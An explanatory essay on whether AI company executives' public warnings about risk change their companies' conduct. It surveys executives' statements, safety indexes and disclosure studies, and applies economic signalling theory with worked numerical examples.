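# Do AI executives' public warnings about risk change what their companies do?

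## What do AI executives say about risk, and what would acting on it mean?

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned for a decade or more that their technology could do great harm. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and is now one of a handful of "frontier" developers, the companies competing to train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its main rivals include Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies' leaders describe dangers that range from lost jobs to AI-assisted biological weapons and systems that escape human control.

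Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another in September 2026. Whether such statements change what a company does depends on exactly what the executives said, what the company could do in response, and what it would have done anyway.

### Four kinds of statement

A statement is anything a company or its leaders say in public about AI risk. Statements vary in how much they commit the speaker to do, from nothing to a great deal.

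A warning can describe a danger without saying what anyone should do about it. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists. The Center wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Unlike a letter that Musk and many others had signed two months earlier, the statement did not ask for a pause in AI development, so a company's leaders could sign it and change nothing without contradicting it. Bill Gates, who also signed, has since said that developers can add safety features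 to current systems without slowing down, according to the Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026).

Executives also give warnings in interviews. Hassabis argued in February 2025 that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race, as reported in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). CBS News covered Amodei's September 2026 television interview under the headline *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"* (2026).

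Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that on 10 June 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the company's detailed proposals, including that "Frontier developers should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator". Amodei explained in the essay that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws, in California, New York and Illinois, because it feared that legislators writing rules too soon would miss the real sources of risk. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* had already criticized this approach. It pointed out that California passed its fairly light disclosure law almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, while Amodei was predicting "powerful AI" within only one or two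 years, and argued that if he believed his own timetable, he was asking for too little. The June proposals partly meet that objection, but they don't bind Anthropic or any other company until a legislature adopts them.

In a conditional offer, the speaker says they would act if others did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models if every other big AI company was willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," and added that a pause by one company or one country is "no use unless the whole world agrees". New Savanna's blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter, along with Wright's objection that this is easy to say when no one expects the other players to agree soon.

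By the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all called for restraint, but the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, described every call as "heavily conditioned". Each would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China and the United States, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company committed to moving first, and none specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Those gaps matter more than the condition itself. If an offer defined the trigger and named a judge, it would start to bind the company that made it once rivals matched it. Without those terms, the company can still say that the time to pause has not come.

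An executive can promise that the company will do something specific. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote in an essay, reported in The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, that Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks while it improved its safeguards. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.) "A six-week delay is very substantial," he argued, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can in principle check whether a company keeps to such a delay, but only Anthropic knows when pretraining would otherwise have begun.

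Executives often mix these kinds of statement in one text. In his November essay, Amodei also asked Congress to let the government halt development of models too powerful to contain, which is a call for rules. Altman told Time magazine in October 2026 that "it is a good time to slow down", and reportedly told his staff that OpenAI was considering slower development and hoped other laboratories would follow. Considering a slowdown does not commit OpenAI to one, though a headline could present it as a promise.

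### Who speaks and who does not

The journalist Lovely collected industry leaders' statements up to December 2024 in *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*. The heads of companies that supply or finance AI sound quite different from the heads of the laboratories. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast, though a few months earlier he had agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, told a reporter that he had never once worried about the technology.

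The Future of Life Institute tracks how far each company's leaders engage with extreme risk, with entries up to November 2025. It found that Anthropic's leaders speak about the subject regularly and proactively, and OpenAI's occasionally. At Google, Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg discuss extreme risks often, while Sundar Pichai, who runs the company, told a 2025 summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". (Lovely found a little-seen segment of a 2023 television interview in which Pichai conceded that humanity might lose control of the technology.) Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, yet his company xAI publishes nothing on extreme risk. At Meta, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed the worry as "complete B.S.", and an announcement of the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction* in 2023 noted that executives from Microsoft and Google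 had signed "but notably not Meta". In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of Mistral, the largest French developer, consistently play down frontier risk.

DeepSeek's chief executive almost never speaks in public, but Reuters reported that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is poor evidence of what he believes. The head of another Chinese developer, Z.ai, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

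Executives also change what they say about risk. In January 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but that November he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". Lovely links the softer tone to OpenAI getting closer to profitability and Altman getting closer to power. Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in October 2023, and a year later he said "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". By September 2026 he was asking for a slowdown. Commercial motives explain this last change less well, since it came about two months before Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest in history. A sceptic could still answer that a reputation for caution is commercially valuable.

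Companies outside the AI laboratories say little publicly about AI risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for 165 terms related to AI and its risks. A language model then coded each matching passage against a list of 24 risks, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and every risk. The study counted any recognition that a risk exists or is relevant as an acknowledgement, whether or not the company described a response. In a test on 500 passages, the model's coding of whether a risk was present matched the human coders' more closely than the human coders' matched one another's.

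Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the top 1,000, the researchers counted each randomly drawn company as nine, which gave an estimate of 62% acknowledging none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Companies that acknowledged a risk tended to mention familiar problems. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts against human goals.

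None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger of a race in which developers sacrifice safety for speed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is in that group, although Hassabis had described that danger to Axios in February 2025. The researchers left out interviews and speeches unless a company had published them as its official position, so an executive can evidently give a public warning that doesn't appear in the documents they counted. The sample also omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which had no listed shares when the researchers drew it in December 2025. The 62% therefore describes listed companies in general more than the AI developers whose executives give warnings, and it measures what companies acknowledge, which may differ from what they do. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some step to reduce AI risk, but they rarely tied the step to a particular risk.

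### What a company could do in response

A company's conduct means the actions that outsiders can in principle check: which models it trains and when, what it releases, how it spends its money, whom it employs, whom it lets inspect its work and what it lobbies for. A company can change one of these without changing the others. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, argued that companies should keep developing models at full speed and delay only their release, as drug makers do with untested compounds. Amodei had asked for the capability of frontier systems to grow more slowly, which is a much larger request.

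OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 shows that a company can be cautious about training but less so about release. After it found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Rodriguez (2026) called the pause expensive and admirable. She also said that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

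Executives' warnings can be compared with their companies' staffing, lobbying, openness to outside testing and spending on safety. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, despite Musk's warnings about AI risk. Evidence on lobbying includes the bills a company supported or opposed. Anthropic, for example, backed state transparency laws. Another measure is whether independent testers see a model before the public does. Spending on safety is probably the hardest to check, because companies seldom report it separately.

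A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic notes that California and New York law already require frontier developers to publish one. Publishing a framework is an action, but most of its contents are promises, and how well outsiders can check them depends on how precisely they are worded. The Future of Life Institute complained that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether a model has reached the point at which its developer promised to act.

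How a company can act on a statement therefore depends on the kind of statement. It keeps a promise by doing what it promised. It can act on a call for rules by supporting a bill that would restrict its own work, and on a conditional offer by helping to meet the condition, for instance by negotiating terms that rivals could verify. A warning alone is compatible with almost any conduct, so critics can rarely show that a company has acted against it.

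The institute concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior", and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. A panel of seven reviewers made that judgement on evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the calls of that autumn. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted, the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer its survey.

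### Sincerity, belief and conduct

People debating executives' warnings tend to conflate three questions, even though answering one doesn't settle the others: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the statement changes what other people believe, and whether it changes what the company does.

People have doubted the executives' sincerity since the one-sentence extinction statement came out. The web address of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ends by asking whether it was a marketing ploy. Three years later, Axios expected Amodei's call for rules to renew that suspicion, and to raise another, that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Altman's 2015 blog post is evidence against the simplest version of the marketing theory, because OpenAI did not yet exist. But it is little evidence that fear restrains anyone.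 A few months later, while co-founding the company, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Self-interest doesn't settle whether warnings change what companies do either, since a company that wants regulation to burden smaller rivals may end up bound by the same law.

The Observer piece claimed that the September 2026 statements had raised public awareness of AI risk to "new heights", but it offered no polling. It also reported Chinese concern that the American calls to slow down were a coordinated attempt to keep China from catching up. Listeners may therefore draw a conclusion the speaker never intended. How much they should infer depends largely on whether the statement was cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice and carries no penalty if false, or a costly signal, which requires more sacrifice than an insincere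 speaker would accept.

The effect on conduct is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what the company would have done if the executive had not made the statement. Suppose a chief executive calls for a slower pace in March, and the company's next training run starts in June instead of April. The speech did not cause the delay if the memory chips for the run were never going to arrive before June. Hassabis said in January 2026 that shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory were already limiting how fast the industry could scale, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

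A warning and a pause may also share a cause. OpenAI stopped its training run after it discovered what Astra could do, and a discovery like that could lead an executive to voice concern in an interview and the company to delay its work in the same week, without the interview causing the delay. A warning's effect can also be missed, because a company that keeps to its schedule after a public warning might have sped up if its chief executive had said nothing.

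## When does a statement tell outsiders anything?

Legislators, investors and customers cannot see directly how careful an AI company is, so they have to infer it from what its leaders say and what they can observe of its actions. Economists and political scientists study this problem as signalling. A sender who knows something gives a message or takes an action, and a receiver who doesn't know it decides how to respond. How much the receiver learns depends on how much more likely one kind of sender is than another to give that message or take that action.

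In an invented example, AI firms are either careful or careless, and each firm knows which it is. Outsiders think any given firm has a 0.3 chance of being careful. If they become sure that a firm is careful, it gains 10 units, whichever type it is, because customers trust it and legislators leave it alone. The gain is proportional to outsiders' belief that the firm is careful, so a belief of 0.3 is worth 3 units and a belief of 0 is worth nothing.

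### Free statements

Suppose outsiders think there is a 0.3 chance that a firm takes the danger of AI seriously. Its chief executive then warns that AI is dangerous and says her firm takes the danger seriously. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because making the statement does not in itself help or hurt the firm. If firms always give this warning, whether or not they take the danger seriously, outsiders who hear it will still put the chance at 0.3.

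Now suppose that 90% of careful firms and 60% of careless firms give the warning. If 30 of 100 firms are careful, 27 of them warn, as do 42 of the 70 careless firms. Of the 69 firms that warn, 27 are careful, so a warning raises the probability that a firm is careful from 0.30 to about 0.39. Outsiders would learn more from silence, because only three of the 31 silent firms are careful, which lowers the probability to about 0.10.

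But a careless firm also has a reason to speak, since it gains as much as a careful one from looking careful and the warning is free. If looking careful were all that mattered to these firms, all of them would speak and belief would go back to 0.3. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result that free messages carry no information if the sender wants the same yes-or-no answer whatever the truth is. He adds that any game of this kind has a "babbling" equilibrium, a stable outcome in which receivers ignore what senders say and senders therefore have no reason to say anything informative.

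Free talk can inform listeners when their interests partly coincide with the speaker's. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model how much it can convey. A sender observes a number and sends a free message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their preferences differ, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the number. The closer their preferences are, the more the receiver can gain from listening.

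To see why, imagine that danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and that legislators want rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. An executive who knows the level wants rules 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because they would hurt her smaller rivals more. Legislators can't take her figures at face value, because she would then add 0.1 to each of them. Wolitzky's equations for this case imply that she can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. Legislators set strictness at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, if she says "below", and at 0.65 if she says "above". An executive who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. Executives who see less danger therefore prefer 0.15 and those who see more prefer 0.65, so they have no reason to misreport. Once the gap between what she wants and what legislators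 want reaches 0.25, they can't learn anything even from this rough statement.

In the example of the two firms, interests partly coincide if a warning brings inspectors as well as trust. A careful firm can accept inspectors, but a careless one may prefer to say nothing. By this reasoning, an executive who asks for a law that would expose careless firms tells outsiders more than one who only describes the danger, but only if legislators might pass the law. If everyone expects them to do nothing, a careless firm risks no more by asking for the law than by warning of the danger.

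Comparisons can be credible even when general claims are not. Wolitzky illustrates this with a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so praising both is useless. But he doesn't mind which one he sells, so the buyer can believe him when he says which is better, and the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, if an AI executive has no stake in whether legislators regulate hacking or biology, they might learn something when he says his models are more dangerous in hacking, even if they discount his general alarm.

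### Costs that only one type will bear

An expensive action may convince outsiders when words do not. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how, using a model in which employers cannot tell in advance which applicants are productive but can see how much education each has. In its numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1, counting effort as well as money, and the more productive group half that. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worth reaching, which confirms the employers' belief that workers who reach it are more productive. If the threshold were below 1, everyone would reach it, and if it were above 2, no one would.

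The education doesn't have to make anyone better at the job. It works as a signal because getting it is a greater burden for less productive workers, which Spence calls the critical assumption. Without that difference, all applicants would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

A delay can be a costly signal for the AI firm, as education is for the applicant. Suppose a firm postpones a release for several months of safety testing. This costs a careful firm 6, since it had planned most of the tests anyway, and a careless firm 14, since it has to hire testers and give up sales it was counting on. If outsiders treat the delay as proof of care, either firm would gain 10 by delaying. That is more than the delay costs the careful firm but less than it costs the careless one, so only the careful firm delays, and outsiders are right to believe it.

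A large sacrifice shows outsiders that a company is careful only if a careless company would not make it too. If the delay cost both types 6, both would find it worthwhile, and if it cost both 14, neither would. A delay half as long, costing the careful company 3 and the careless one 7, would also fail to distinguish them, because the careless company could copy it and come out 3 ahead. When Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of a new model "very substantial", he was making a claim about its size, but outsiders also need to know whether a less careful company would have refused to delay as long.

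Signalling can leave even the careful firm worse off. Without signals, every firm gains 3 from what outsiders believe about it. With the delay, the careful firm ends up with 4 and the careless firm with nothing. If the delay took 8 from the careful firm, it would end up with only 2, but it would still have to delay because outsiders would take a prompt release as proof of carelessness. Spence found that the more productive workers in his model could be worse off in the same way. A careful firm in this position has a selfish reason to welcome any inspection that would prove it is careful at a smaller loss.

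Spence chose job seekers because they send signals too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. He noted that people who are in a market repeatedly may report accurately now so that others will believe them later. The heads of AI companies testify, publish and give interviews year after year, so concern for their reputations could keep them accurate even in statements that require no sacrifice. This works only if listeners remember their statements and hold inaccurate ones against them.

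### Paying now and paying later

The political scientist James Fearon applied these ideas to crises between states in 1997. Quek (2020) quotes his two definitions in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A state sinks costs when it takes an action that is immediately expensive but doesn't change the value of fighting relative to giving way. It ties its hands when it does something "that increases the costs of backing down" if a challenge comes, but costs nothing if there is no challenge.

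A completed delay is a sunk cost. A promise with a penalty attached ties the firm's hands, and it can separate careful firms from careless ones at a smaller loss to the careful firms. Suppose a firm promises to run certain tests before every release, and will lose 15 if it breaks its word. Careful firms break such promises 10% of the time, through accident or bad luck, and careless firms 80%. The average loss is therefore 1.5 for a careful firm and 12 for a careless one. Since the benefit is 10, only careful firms make the promise. They keep 8.5 of the benefit, compared with 4 under the delay.

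These results depend on outsiders punishing breaches. Suppose that 70% of breaches go unpunished, for example because the company does the tests late without telling anyone, or makes a silent revision, changing the commitment in a way that its own account of the change doesn't identify. The expected penalty falls to 0.45 for a careful firm and 3.6 for a careless one. Both are far below the benefit of 10, so both types promise, and a promise that everyone makes leaves belief at 0.3. (Strictly, a belief of 0.3 is worth only 3, which is less than 3.6, so about a quarter of careless firms would stop promising and belief would settle at 0.36, which is hardly better.) To separate the types again, outsiders would have to punish more than five in every six breaches, or raise the penalty from 15 to about 42.

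Outsiders can still learn from what a company does after such a promise. If they see every breach but leave 70% unpunished, a company that keeps its word raises their belief from 0.3 to 0.66. If that 70% goes unpunished because nobody notices, a record with no known breaches raises it only to 0.35. Independent access to a company's work is therefore valuable even if it leads to no penalty.

Quek pointed out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on keeping one's word. Combining these differences gives four mechanisms, so he added the two that were missing. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. The sender incurs reducible costs in advance but recovers some of them by following through. For example, a state that evacuates civilians from a border spends money up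 front and benefits from the evacuation if it goes to war. Similarly, an AI company that builds a laboratory for the tests it has promised gets full value from it only by running them.

He then tested how people judge each kind. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and gave them all the same story, in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant read about one mechanism, with its cost set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were as follows.

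| Kind of cost | When X pays | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Already, with no refund | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Already, with a refund if it follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

A small cost made the threat more credible than no cost under only one of the four mechanisms, reducible costs. Fearon had suspected that small costs might not help, since a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a bigger one. Instalment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between a cost of 10 and a cost of 0 was small enough to be chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs, and senders can sometimes stop before they have paid every instalment. A company has paid nothing on the day it announces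 a delay, and the delay becomes a sunk cost only as the weeks go by.

People also believe costless statements more often than the theory predicts. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of participants who read about a costless threat still found it credible. In an earlier study, also by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents backed down just as often without the signal as with it. These experiments used stylised threats between unnamed countries and told participants exactly what each signal cost, which outsiders judging an AI company seldom know. The results are still a reason to doubt that listeners distinguish costless statements from costly ones as reliably as the models assume.

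### *Decoding Intentions* and the OpenAI board

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, which applied the four mechanisms to AI. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy and a member of OpenAI's board at the time, co-wrote it. It was written for policymakers who need to judge what governments and companies intend to do. Two of its three case studies were about governments and covered military AI and AI that respects democratic values. The third was about companies that release large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

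CSET gave an AI example of each mechanism. It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres, brings instalment costs. Research into models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost, because the company may recover the expense later. Fitting one of these categories doesn't establish that an action informs anyone. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if somebody would notice a missed test and penalise the company for it.

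The case study on companies compared how OpenAI and Anthropic released their models. OpenAI published a "system card" alongside GPT-4, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similar product. Toner and her co-authors treated both as attempts to go beyond statements, but they thought Anthropic's was more convincing. They classed the revenue it might have lost as an instalment cost. They also criticised the launch of ChatGPT for stoking hype and perhaps setting off a "race to the bottom" in safety, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

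Amodei has since described the delay himself, in a February 2026 podcast interview. NDTV reported him saying that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and kept it back because a release might have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Claude reached the public in March 2023. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reported that, in the same interview, he said the choice clearly hurt Anthropic's business because the company lost the lead in consumer AI.

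This is the sender's own account, given more than three years later, when a reputation for restraint was valuable to him. Anthropic plausibly did lose a lead by delaying, but nobody in 2022 knew how popular chatbots would become, so it may have expected to give up much less than it did. To judge what the delay shows, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic expected to lose at the time, and whether a careless firm would have expected to lose more. The delay is still better evidence of care than a warning would have been, because Anthropic gave up something it could have had.

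Altman reprimanded Toner over the paper in an email, saying it had put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach, according to Futurism's summary of a New York Times account. In the following weeks he tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which also cited the Times. The Decoder wrote that a source had told the New Yorker that Altman played board members off against one another to do it.

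In November 2023 Toner and other directors dismissed Altman instead. He was back within five days, after most of the staff had protested, and Toner left the board. Axios (2023) called the paper "one source of tension" between the two sides, which is about as much as the evidence supports. After stepping down, Toner wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Robison, 2023). The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that the paper was only a pretext (comment reproduced in Willison, 2023). He thought Altman wanted Toner gone because her departure would give him a temporary majority, which he could use to appoint friendly directors and keep control for good.

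If Altman's stated reason was the real one, he thought a comparison in a think-tank paper was dangerous enough to confront a director over it. That would be modest evidence that AI companies put a high value on looking careful, at least when a regulator is watching. If Gwern is right, the episode is evidence about control of the board and provides little evidence about signalling. Both readings could be true, since Altman may have disliked the paper and also seen a use for it.

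### Mixed motives and the price of honesty

A firm may take an expensive action for reasons unrelated to care. Spence allowed for this in a footnote, saying that people may also enjoy education or want the status it brings, and that those benefits belong in the calculation. Suppose the delay in the example also gives a careless firm time to fix a security flaw that would have cost it 5. Its net cost of delaying drops from 14 to 9, which is less than 10, so it will delay too. An outsider who sees only the delay and its cost will mistake the careless firm for a careful one.

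In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the model was extremely capable at hacking, and that the company published a 244-page system card and gave access only to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Forgoing general sales of its most capable model was probably a real sacrifice, but a careless company might also have held the model back for fear that the public would blame it for a wave of attacks. The decision is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic treats dangers that people could easily trace to it than of how it treats other dangers.

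Costs are also hard to compare between organisations. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries. A delay that would ruin a company about to run out of money may barely affect one with a rich parent company.

The theory was also developed largely to explain threats, while a company that talks about safety is usually trying to reassure. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is harder. A state that really will fight can stake its reputation on a threat without loss because it doesn't expect to back down, and any weapons it buys to prove its resolve are useful in the war. But a state that disarms to prove it is peaceful becomes vulnerable to every other state. Many honest states therefore avoid strong signals,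 which makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass as honest.

Yoder writes only about states, but a careful AI firm faces much the same difficulty, because delay exposes it to its rivals. If competition raises the loss from delaying from 6 to 11, even a careful firm won't delay for a gain of 10. Neither type of firm then sends the signal, and outsiders' belief stays at 0.3. So outsiders can't conclude that a company is careless just because it doesn't send the signal. Executives could also have an honest reason for offering to pause only if their rivals do, since a joint pause would spare a careful firm most of its loss. But outsiders can't learn which firms are careful from a pause that every firm has to join, however much good it does.

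Penalties may also be weaker for broken assurances. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. Shareholders might be similarly lenient toward a company that breaks a promise to slow down, since many of them would profit from the breach.

Yoder warns against treating a rising state's present conduct as a guide to its future, because a state has reason to cooperate while it is weak and others could still hold it back, whatever it plans to do later. Similarly, an AI company that needs legislators' goodwill this year may need it less once governments and large businesses depend on its products. A promise it makes now could be sincere and still be poor evidence of what it will do then.

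Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. One remedy he describes is for the receiver to take some precautions against everyone, so that a dishonest sender gains less by pretending. Legislators could do this by applying the same basic checks to every AI firm, whatever it said about itself. Suppose these checks cut the gain from seeming careful from 10 to 3. The promise whose breaches mostly went unpunished would now distinguish careful firms from careless ones. A careful firm would still make the promise because its expected loss would be only 0.45, while a careless firm would not because it would expect to lose 3.6 to gain 3.

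## Do safety statements lower the pressure for outside rules?

Many critics of AI companies think that safety talk protects the companies from regulation. In their account, when an executive acknowledges a danger and presents her company as able to manage it, people who feared that nobody was dealing with the danger worry less, and fewer of them demand binding rules. For example, a chief executive might tell a newspaper that her next model could help someone make a biological weapon, but that specialists test every model for this before release. A reader who had wanted a licensing law for AI may then conclude that the company is handling the problem.

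The same interview could instead lead a reader who had never connected chatbots with biological weapons to want a licensing law. It contains both a warning and an assurance, so its effect on demand for rules depends on which of the two people respond to more strongly, not on whether the executive was sincere. An honest account of real safety work may reassure voters more than a cynical one, and so weaken support for a law more.

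### Acknowledging a risk, then offering a remedy

Executives often follow a warning with an assurance, at least in writing. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied how influential people in AI express what he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. He listed 19 people with the power to decide how companies fund, build and deploy AI. Most were chief executives or technology chiefs, and five were partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He then looked for book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017.

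He found 32 texts and kept 14, two each from the seven people who had written most on the subject. Four of the seven run AI companies or divisions: Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The other three, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, are investors.

Pérez-Urbina scored each text by labelling its sentences. A sentence that acknowledged a risk counted one point against the doctrine. A sentence that answered a concern with a technical fix counted two points for it, and one that proposed a remedy not based mainly on technology counted two points against. He then divided each total by the text's length in thousands of words. Suppose a 2,000-word essay acknowledges risks in six sentences and proposes technical fixes in four. It scores 3 against the doctrine and 4 for it, so it leans slightly towards the doctrine despite having more sentences about risks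 than fixes.

In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then moved to manage, justify or resolve the concern in a way that favoured technology. The exception, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no concerns. In a typical example, Taneja's book with Kevin Maney warns of the damage that a biased or rogue AI could do, and promises that companies whose technology does good and avoids harm "will win in the years to come". Pérez-Urbina warns that if readers meet this pattern often enough, they come to see more technology as the natural response to harm from technology, and other remedies start to seem impractical.

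A close reading like this can show that the pattern is common and how writers construct it, but not why they use it. An executive who sincerely feared a danger would also say what she was doing about it. If careful and careless companies both write this way, outsiders can hardly use the pattern to tell them apart. Pérez-Urbina also had no comparison group, such as essays by academics or campaigners, who may follow a warning with a remedy just as often.

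The count of 13 also includes very different texts. Amodei's remarks on Anthropic's safety framework, prepared for a government summit in November 2023, scored heavily against the doctrine, while Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* scored heavily for it. Pérez-Urbina identified a milder outlook, which he calls benign techno-optimism, in one essay each by Suleyman and Amodei. Both essays combine high hopes for AI with remedies that rely on laws or institutions. He suspects that even this outlook could help the industry stay in charge of its own oversight, but he raises this as a question and doesn't claim to have shown it.

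The sample leaves out most interviews and speeches, where executives have given many of their best-known warnings. Musk and Hassabis are missing because neither had published a long enough text of the right kind. Pérez-Urbina collected the texts in March 2025, before the calls for a slowdown in 2026. The labels are one scholar's judgement, although he published his coding scheme and tried to read each text both sympathetically and critically.

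He did not measure how readers reacted, and he called for surveys and experiments that would. A direct test could give people one of three versions of an article about AI: one with an executive's warning, one with the warning followed by a description of her company's safety work, and one with neither. The researchers would ask everyone whether they supported a particular law. Comparing the warning alone with neither would show how much the warning adds to support for the law, and comparing the two versions with a warning would show how much the description of safety work reduces it.

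### How voluntary measures affect support for regulation

Experiments in environmental policy have tested a similar assurance. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) suspected that companies can influence government without lobbying, by adopting modest restraints that make stricter laws seem unnecessary. They tested how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when companies set up voluntary environmental programmes.

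Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much tougher government regulation. The effect on activists and officials is more surprising, since people who work on an issue might be expected to notice when a company offers too little. One of the three researchers explained in a summary for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that firms may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so burdensome regulation isn't needed. He suggested that stock exchanges might prevent a tax this way by installing circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

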